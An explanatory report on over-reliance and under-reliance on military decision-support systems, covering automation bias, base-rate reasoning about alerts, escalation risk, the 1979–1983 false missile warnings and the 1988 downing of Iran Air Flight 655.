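# Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI decision-support systems, and the risk of escalation

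## What decision-support systems do and how people misjudge them

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to sort radar tracks, search imagery, rank possible targets and compare plans. Some contain artificial intelligence (AI); others run on fixed rules that engineers wrote decades ago. Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its accuracy in the situation warrants, and under-reliance means depending on it less than that. In an office, either mistake usually wastes time or money. In a military crisis, it can lead people to attack the wrong aircraft or ignore a true warning, and another government may respond before anyone has discovered the mistake.

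### Between the sensor and the decision

Raw sensor data rarely reaches a commander. In air defence, radar echoes first become a track, a moving point with a position, course and speed. Software or an operator then gives the track an identity, and further software may rank it against other tracks and propose a response. Some information is lost along the way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a setting of Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system, that removes tracks from the operator's display if they meet preset criteria for clutter such as weather, so the operator cannot question them.

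Higher up the chain of command, decision-support systems take in broader inputs and produce vaguer outputs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that commanders want AI mainly for the operational level of war, where they must combine a lot of information quickly. A system at that level might summarise intelligence reports or estimate what an enemy will do next.

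An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system, can be either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting. Kahn and her co-authors describe its operating modes and those of Aegis. Under manual identification, the operator judges whether a track is friendly, unknown or hostile, using its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an automatic radio query that friendly aircraft can answer. Under automatic identification, the software assigns that label. In Patriot's semi-automatic engagement mode, the software also picks out and prioritises threats, but a person must fire. In automatic engagement mode, the system fires at anything that meets the set parameters unless a person stops it.

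The setting determines who triggers an action, but not how much thought they give it. An operator who confirms every proposal within seconds adds little to the software's output. For this reason, Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security.

### Bias, aversion and calibrated trust

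An analyst over-relies on an image classifier if she accepts its label every time it identifies a vehicle as a tank, even though it has a poor record in snow. Kahn describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A pilot who distrusted the computer and grabbed the stick would be under-relying on it.

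Automation bias, which is narrower than over-reliance, is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated engine fire. Three quarters of them complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist, so the automation accounts for 50 of the 75 percentage points. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a pilot using autopilot might let the aircraft drift off its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the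 altimeter shows the discrepancy.

In both examples, contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues count following a wrong instruction as automation bias only when such evidence is available. They call the bias weak when people never look at the evidence and strong when people see it but defer to the machine anyway. A better display may help people with the weak form but do nothing for those with the strong form.

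Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice even when it is likely to be better than the alternative. It often follows a visible mistake. For example, an analyst might stop using a classifier after seeing it label a bus as a missile launcher, even though she makes such errors more often than it does. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's accuracy in the situation at hand. An operator with calibrated trust accepts a ship classifier's labels on the open sea, where it has tested well, and checks them near a crowded coast, where it has not.

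There is plenty of evidence for automation bias, but most of it comes from aviation and medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size depends on the task, the interface and whether users are held accountable for the result. In one randomised experiment cited in the report, 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

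Researchers long thought of automation bias as a problem of divided attention, as when a pilot has too many dials to watch. In their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found it in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. A target analyst with one image and no second source is in a similar position. Few of the studies in the review reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, which is a reason for caution about the size of the effect.

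Most research still finds better overall performance with clinical decision support than without it, although such systems introduce new errors that often go unrecognised (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011, *Automation bias*). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* records both effects in one experiment. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software had failed to flag and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong, but they made far fewer prescribing errors when the software flagged an error correctly.

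### Two rates, and why they move separately

Wherever researchers know which advice was right, they can count both mistakes:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Suppose that a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and that anyone who rejects a recommendation does the opposite. Four invented operators would score as follows.

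| Operator's habit | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 20/20 = 100% | 0/80 = 0% | 20 |
| Rejects half at random | 10/20 = 50% | 40/80 = 50% | 50 |
| Rejects everything | 0/20 = 0% | 80/80 = 100% | 80 |
| Checks, and catches most errors | 5/20 = 25% | 4/80 = 5% | 9 |

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates have different denominators, so one can fall without the other falling. Someone who follows advice with a fixed probability *p*, whatever its quality, has an over-reliance rate of *p* and an under-reliance rate of 1 − *p*. A blanket instruction to be more sceptical lowers *p*, which reduces over-reliance but raises under-reliance by the same amount. The operator who rejects advice at random has half the over-reliance rate of the one who follows everything, but makes two and a half times as many wrong decisions. Both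 rates can fall only if the person can tell right advice from wrong, which takes some independent information and the time to use it.

A high over-reliance rate also does not prove bad judgement. An operator with no independent information does best by following this system every time, which gives an over-reliance rate of 100%. In that case, whoever expected the operator to catch errors is at fault.

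Outside the laboratory, it is hard to count how many of a system's recommendations were right and how many were wrong. After an operator rejects a proposed target, for example, nobody may ever learn whether the proposal was right. Most measurements of over-reliance and under-reliance rates therefore come from experiments in which the researchers planted the wrong advice themselves.

### Why people misjudge a system's boundary

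Every decision-support system is built and tested for particular conditions and checks only certain things. A program may confirm that a missile can reach a set of coordinates without checking what is there. People who take that confirmation to mean the target has also been checked have misjudged the system's limits, even if the software worked perfectly.

A system's good record is one cause of over-reliance. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* notes a link between automation bias and consistently high model accuracy. Consistently accurate automation produces more automation-bias errors than automation whose accuracy varies, probably because users of an erratic aid see enough mistakes to keep checking, while users of a consistent one find that checking almost never turns up an error. The more accurate aid can still leave fewer errors overall. If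 it errs once in 100 cases and its users catch nothing, one error remains, whereas if a less accurate aid errs 20 times and its users catch three quarters of the errors, five remain. But users of the more accurate aid have no recent experience of what failure looks like, and they may also have lost some of the skill needed to notice it. One clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

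The way a system presents its output can also hide the boundary. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can state false information confidently and fabricate a justification for it, and CSET warns that this may make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Asking the system to explain itself has mixed results. In the clinical study that linked accuracy to bias, explanations led users to reflect for longer when they disagreed with the model. But the study's review of earlier work also found evidence that explanations can give a false impression of rigour and make serious errors harder to spot.

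Users can easily overlook the age of the data. A map symbol for a missile launcher looks the same whether a satellite photographed the launcher an hour ago or last spring, unless the designer chose to show the date. The software can process an old record correctly and still return a high-confidence answer about a place that has since changed. A test on fresh data doesn't measure how accurate the system is on old data.

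AI systems also tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and in war an enemy creates such settings deliberately by trying to deceive the sensors. CSET distinguishes between predicting where a missile will land, which relies on physical laws, and predicting what an opposing commander will do, which relies on sparse, indirect data about human behaviour. No amount of computation removes the uncertainty in the second kind of prediction. Users can easily miss this difference because the same interface may show both predictions as a line on a map.

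Time pressure might be expected to make these misjudgements worse, but the evidence is mixed. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that operators pay less attention to automated equipment, a lapse known as complacency, when other tasks compete for their attention. Lyell and Coiera likewise associate automation bias with mental load. In the prescribing experiment, however, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected the errors, contrary to what the experimenters expected. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a study in which people classified vessels with an automated aid, suggests that operators under heavy workload may stop updating their view of the aid and fall back on earlier judgements of its reliability. This is conjecture, because the study's participants had only one task. If it is correct, an operator in a crisis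 would rely on impressions of the aid formed in peacetime, when conditions were very different.

Kahn and colleagues sort the causes by where someone could intervene: the user, the technical design, and the organisation.

For users, the problem is a gap between what they believe a system can do and what it can actually do. One example is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay attentive. Shortly before the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president at the time, Jon McNeill, wrote after a test drive that he had grown so comfortable that he missed exits while busy with emails and calls. The driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. McNeill knew he was misusing the product, which suggests that knowing a system's limits is not enough to make people respect them.

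Design can mislead even pilots, who have far more training than drivers. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but did not communicate the change well to pilots. Investigators later found that pilots did not respond to unintended activations as Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the problem was too much information. After the autopilot shut off, the flight management system produced so many warnings that the crew struggled to recognise a stall.

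Organisations shape reliance through doctrine, training and incentives. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters on evidence from a faulty accounting system that contained no AI, because its managers found mass embezzlement easier to believe than a software fault. Armed forces have unusual control over the people who use their systems, and can lead them to rely more or less on similar equipment. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the US Army favoured automatic operation of Patriot while the Navy trained Aegis crews to favour human decisions, and both services have made lethal mistakes.

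The levels interact, but people tend to blame the user because the user acted last. An operator who accepts a wrong target may be careless, or may have a display that doesn't show the date of the data and a commander who measures performance by the number of targets approved.

### What an alert is worth

Even a user who knows a system's test results exactly can misjudge a particular alert. Judging it correctly also requires the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is before any alert arrives.

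Take a warning system that detects 99% of real threats and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events, and suppose that one event in 1,000 is a real threat. Among 100,000 events there will be 100 threats, of which the system detects 99. There will also be 99,900 harmless events, and 1% of those, 999, will set off an alert. Of the 1,098 alerts in total, 99 are right, or about 9%. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the general formula is

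P(threat given an alert) = *d* × *b* ÷ [*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

"99% accurate" is a fair description of this system, even though ten of every eleven alerts are false. The absence of an alert is more reliable, since only one of the 98,902 events that set off no alert is a threat. The reliability of an alert also depends on how common threats are. If one event in 20 were a threat, as might be the case in an open war, the same alert would be right about 84% of the time. Calibrated users would therefore adjust their trust in alerts as threats become more or less common, even when the system itself stays the same.

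A second alert from an independent system of equal quality would raise the 9% to about 91%. That calculation depends on the two systems being independent. If both use the same sensor or the same outdated database, the second alert may add no information, even if their agreement looks reassuring.

Whether to act depends on costs as well as on probability. Let *p* be the probability of a real threat, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision in the same circumstances. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is a mistake only if there is no threat. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

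*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is one half, and an alert that is right 9% of the time falls far short. To justify acting on it, a miss would have to be about ten times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true of sending a crew to its stations or asking for a second sensor reading, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes. It is much harder to show for firing a missile. The rule applies to each possible response separately, so the same alert can warrant a precaution but not an attack. The inputs are hard to estimate, because base rates for rare events such as a surprise attack are guesses and the harm from a false alarm may depend on how another state reacts to it.

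### Escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as the use of heavier weapons, attacks on a new class of targets or the entry of another country. Governments often escalate on purpose. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. For example, an air force might destroy a radar to protect its bombers, unaware that the opponent also relies on that radar to detect nuclear missiles. Accidental escalation comes from an act nobody intended, such as a missile launch caused by a malfunction or an attack on a neutral transport aircraft by an air-defence crew that mistook it for a bomber.

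Kahn argues that inadvertent escalation is one of the dangers of automation bias in national security, but does not measure the risk. Based on the definitions of escalation, misplaced trust in software that identifies aircraft could lead to an accidental attack. If the software instead estimates how an opponent will interpret a strike, misplaced trust could lead a government to order the strike it intended but misjudge the opponent's response.

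## False missile warnings, 1979–1983

A missile-warning network is a decision-support system in which computers turn sensor data into warnings, and officers and political leaders decide how to respond. Between 1979 and 1983, American computers repeatedly gave false warnings of Soviet attacks, and a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of an American one. The causes were conventional computer and sensor failures, not AI failures.

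### How the American network checked a warning

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command, ran the American warning network from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the network, describes a two-step check. Satellites first detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and minutes later ground radars should pick up the missile itself. Something on the ground that glows like a rocket can trigger a satellite detection but will not produce a radar track, so the radar provides independent evidence.

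The satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to four command posts, including NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and sent the results to the other three posts.

A missile warning left little time to respond. A land-based Soviet missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner and destroy the command posts. During a false alarm about a submarine launch off Oregon, Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

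Officers assessed a possible attack in up to three conference calls. Duty officers held the first, a missile display conference. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders. The third, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

### Test data on a live display, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The computer was displaying a test scenario, but the staff could not immediately tell that from the screen. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a secret memorandum to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

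The same warning appeared at the other command posts. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) gives this as a reason the alert did not look like a local glitch. But NORAD's computer supplied all the screens, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The direct lines from the sensors were more useful. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared.

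By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without Carter on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Later accounts disagree. Wright says bomber crews went to their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) says bomber and missile forces were on "full alert". Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands involved. The later accounts may have mixed in details from June 1980, when bomber crews did go to their aircraft.

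Retellings have also simplified the cause. Press reports at the time, and Wright decades later, blamed someone who loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had instead passed onto the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce. In March 1980 NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. After the false alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

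Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected the American response as it happened or whether the Soviet leadership learned of it from the newspapers.

### A faulty circuit, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines, so they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

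Hart and Goldwater traced the fault to the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. SAC could not tell from its display whether a number came from a sensor or from the faulty circuit, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

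All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon duty officer still convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. As a result, the airborne command post of US forces in the Pacific took off and stayed up for several hours, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

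On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. Some SAC crews started their engines again. GAO lists the incident as another threat assessment conference, but a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the response below that level. Hart and Goldwater's list of conferences also omits it. Brown told Carter in July that the suspected circuit had not failed again under tests, so the diagnosis was less certain than the story of the 46-cent chip suggests.

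In a well-known story about one of these nights, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the alarm better, and a circuit turning zeros into twos could have produced the figure 2,200. But the story is Gates's recollection of what Brzezinski told him.

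Official judgements of the danger varied. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. In 1985 testimony, GAO said that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two statements are compatible, because a premature reaction could mean starting a bomber's engines, which is much easier to reverse than launching a missile.

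### The Soviet satellite alert, September 1983

The evidence for the Soviet case is weaker because it consists mainly of interviews that Stanislav Petrov gave years later and statements by other Soviet officers, rather than declassified records from the night of the incident.

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet early-warning satellites in the early hours of 26 September 1983. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that year. Petrov told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a red screen, with the reliability of the alert marked "highest". The system then reported four more launches. The false alarm is usually attributed to sunlight reflected from clouds, which the satellites registered as rocket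 exhaust. Petrov could not distinguish the two using the warning on the screen.

He reported the alarm as false, and gave several reasons over the years. The first was that an American first strike would have had to destroy as much of the Soviet arsenal as possible, and five missiles would have left most of it intact for retaliation. The small number was a good reason to doubt the alarm but didn't prove it false, because Soviet leaders also worried about a strike aimed only at the leadership and its communications.

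Petrov also knew that the satellite system was new. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) quotes Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, as saying that the system was still in trial operation and that the duty officers had no experience of such an alarm.

The third reason was that ground radar, which Petrov considered more reliable than the satellites, did not confirm a launch. But the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) notes that those radars could detect incoming missiles only well after launch. Petrov said in one interview that he had called his superiors two minutes after the alarm. If so, the radars would probably have shown nothing even in a real attack, and the lack of a detection was only weak evidence against one. It would have become strong evidence only once the missiles should have come into view.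 Petrov was far from certain. He told the Associated Press that he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was and had no time to think about not wanting to start a nuclear war, as his character says in a film about the incident.

On his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, disputes the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres, ending with the General Staff, stood between Petrov and a decision. If all of them had believed the warning, the most drastic step would have been a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. In Podvig's account, the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The BBC, by contrast, calls a retaliatory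 strike "almost certain" in the political climate of the time.

Podvig's version is more convincing than the BBC's general remark about the political climate because he describes the procedure in detail. He still thinks Petrov deserves praise, partly because the system's designers took pride in having computers rather than people assess the signals, so contradicting them took courage. He also concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The PIR Center's article goes further, calling the night routine and pointing to inconsistencies in Petrov's interviews. For example, he said in some that he was forbidden to use information from the operators watching the monitors, and in others that their failure to see a launch helped him decide. These inconsistencies weaken his account of the details, but they don't show that a five-missile alarm was routine.

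An American warning could in principle have led more directly to a launch, because by 1979 the US war plan included an option to fire land-based missiles in response to electronic warning, before Soviet warheads had landed. Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this (National Security Archive, 2019).

### Distrust and repeated false alarms

Distrust of the machines, which is usually credited with preventing a catastrophe, explains Petrov's response better than the Americans'. SAC's controllers first acted on the warnings, taking precautions they could reverse, and stood down when sensor data contradicted NORAD's messages. Distrust alone would not have been enough to determine which was right. The controllers could tell because the faults in 1979 and 1980 both lay downstream of the sensors, and the direct lines from the sensors bypassed those faults. A fault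 in the satellites themselves would have appeared on the direct lines too, and the controllers would have had to wait for radar.

If the missiles had been real, the same distrust would have been a grave error. Bombers could have been destroyed on the ground, and leaders would have lost minutes of warning. On Podvig's account, the Soviet layers of command would have limited this mistake as well, because radar and then the explosions would have revealed the attack even if an officer had dismissed the alarm. Petrov's judgement looks wise because the alarm was false, but he could have been wrong on the same evidence.

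Officers also had good reason to expect any alarm to be false. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, about detections that might have threatened North America. There was roughly one every four days, and none involved an attack. Some followed real missile launches. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, describes Soviet launches in March 1980 for which the range of possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

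Given this record and the low base rate of nuclear attacks, officers could reasonably expect a warning to be false. That expectation becomes under-reliance when they stop checking warnings, or need so much confirmation that they would respond to a true one too late. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained in November 1979 of "complacency" about false alerts. His remark and the counts make this danger plausible, but they do not show whether anyone reacted more slowly. The milder response in June 1980, when no fighters took off, could reflect better procedures or growing disbelief.

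After the controllers had recognised the June data as false, there was "an air of confusion" while they searched for the source. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began during such a search. One of the remedies was a new instruction to SAC's duty officer, who until then had alerted the bomber force at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. This made needless alerts less likely but would briefly delay the alert if an attack was real. GAO found in 1985 that the false reports had continued.

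### Would operators doubt an accurate AI?

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that an officer in Petrov's position today might be much less willing to question the machine, because people are growing used to relying on algorithms in daily life. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that verifying warnings from AI in nuclear early warning could use up the extra time that supporters hope faster processing will give leaders to decide. People would have to verify every warning, because even a very accurate system can make a rare mistake, and that mistake could start a nuclear war. The time saved would be particularly likely to be lost if nobody could see how the AI had reached its conclusion.

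Both works offer arguments rather than experiments on warning officers. Their best support comes from experiments in other fields, which found that people miss more of an aid's errors when it is consistently accurate. That finding may not carry over directly, because people in those experiments see the aid give many right answers, while a warning officer has never seen a correct report of a nuclear attack. But the officer would see the system identify test launches and raise no alarm over harmless events, which could build the same kind of trust.

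If an AI eliminated most false alarms, officers would be right to take its rare alerts more seriously than those of 1979, but they could easily trust them too much. If a real attack came once in a thousand years and the system gave one false alarm a decade, about 99 of every 100 alerts would still be false, even though an officer might serve an entire career without seeing a false alarm.

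## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew mistook it for a fighter diving to attack them. In the missile-warning incidents, by contrast, the displays were wrong and officers discovered the error in time.

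The main evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's computers, which recorded the aircraft's movements second by second. The tapes also recorded which buttons most operators pressed, but not those pressed at the stations of the captain and his two closest advisers.

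### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking shipping in the Persian Gulf, where US warships had escorted tankers since 1987. After an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the USS Stark that year, the US reminded its commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In April 1988, US and Iranian forces fought in the Gulf, and Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Iran later moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

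On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship began shelling the boats at 10:13 Iranian time and was still firing when Flight 655 took off for Dubai.

| Time | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after take-off | Flight 655 left 27 minutes late. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", and the identification supervisor looked at the schedule of civil flights. |
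| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship sent its first radio warning. |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator tagged the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen. |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The Vincennes told its headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. Headquarters agreed, but told it to give a warning first. An officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. |
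| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers held fire, because nobody had detected the radar emissions that would have helped to confirm a fighter. |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | A sailor began calling out updates on the aircraft, and soon reported that it was descending. |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Rogers fired two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. |

Meanwhile, one of the ship's two main guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the Vincennes turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the command centre. Rogers considered the boats the more immediate threat and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.

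Those reports, and what the crew later told investigators, differed from the tapes on almost every point:

| | Tapes | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet | Mostly 6,000–8,000 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing throughout | Descending |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | About 445–450 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode III, code 6675, and briefly Mode II, code 1100 |
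| Course | Inside the airway | Veering off to attack |

A transponder answers the automatic radio query used to identify friendly aircraft. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. A Mode II reply suggested a military aircraft, and the Airbus had no equipment to send one.

### What Aegis did and did not identify

Aegis recorded the aircraft's climb but did not identify it as an airliner, although Kahn and colleagues write that the system worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its operators could not even tell an aircraft's size from the radar. The crew assigned the labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14".

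The data fitted an airliner but did not rule out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. The machine therefore made no correct identification for the crew to reject.

The crew under-relied on the altitude data from the ship's computers. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the report of a descent without checking it, although the console in front of him would have shown a climb. He told investigators that the data "doesn't mean anything" to him, because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers normally left the consoles to operators who were better trained to read them. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's computers.

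The crew relied too heavily on a single Mode II transponder reply while neglecting a continuous and accurate record of the aircraft's altitude. The supervisor had queried the aircraft using a separate unit that accepted replies only from a chosen distance. This setting did not follow the target, so unless he kept adjusting it, the unit went on picking up replies from around Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried signals unusually far. The Mode II reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, an explanation that General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, found plausible. The reply never recurred, and the main system showed only Mode III.

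### Altitude and track numbers

The captain and his advisers sat before four large screens that showed aircraft and ships as symbols on a map. These screens could not display live altitude, which operators had to read as a number on a small display at their own consoles. Nothing there showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to remember or write down successive readings to find out. The large screens also showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide, so an aircraft three or four miles from the centre could seem to be off course.

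Track numbers may have added to the confusion. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* recounts a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, in which the Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474 while the frigate USS Sides labelled it 4131. The computer identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, kept 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy plane that was about to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. It did not alert the operators to the change. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have seen data on the wrong aircraft.

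The inquiry's timeline partly supports this. At 10:22, one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew wrongly attributed to the airliner. But the aircraft was at 11,900 feet, far above the altitudes most of them remembered, and the system dropped the track 40 seconds later. The mix-up therefore explains the wrong speed better than the wrong altitude.

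Ding also cites the possibility that someone mistook the shrinking distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. Several crew members remembered an altitude at or near 7,800 feet, which appears on the tapes only after the missiles hit, so some may have been recalling a reading from the falling wreck. None of these explanations is proven, and Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake of all.

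### The crew's expectation of an attack

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested a different cause, "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way may misperceive data that contradict it. The early reports fit this idea, since some of the crew recalled hearing about an F-14, or a possible F-4, in the first minute, before the supervisor had reported the Mode II code. Those memories may be unreliable, because everyone later learned what the crew thought they had shot down.

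The crew had reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. But the ships never challenged most airliners. In one week of July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in Oman. The relevant base rate depends on whether Flight 655 is grouped with the aircraft that ships found suspicious or with all aircraft leaving an airfield shared by military and commercial flights, and the crew had only minutes to work that out.

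The airliner's silence strengthened the crew's suspicion. Some of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and the inquiry conceded that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Only one warning in the inquiry's timeline quoted the airliner's transponder code, and the Sides sent it less than a minute before Rogers fired. A separate investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, pointed to the warships' inability to monitor ordinary civil air-traffic-control frequencies.

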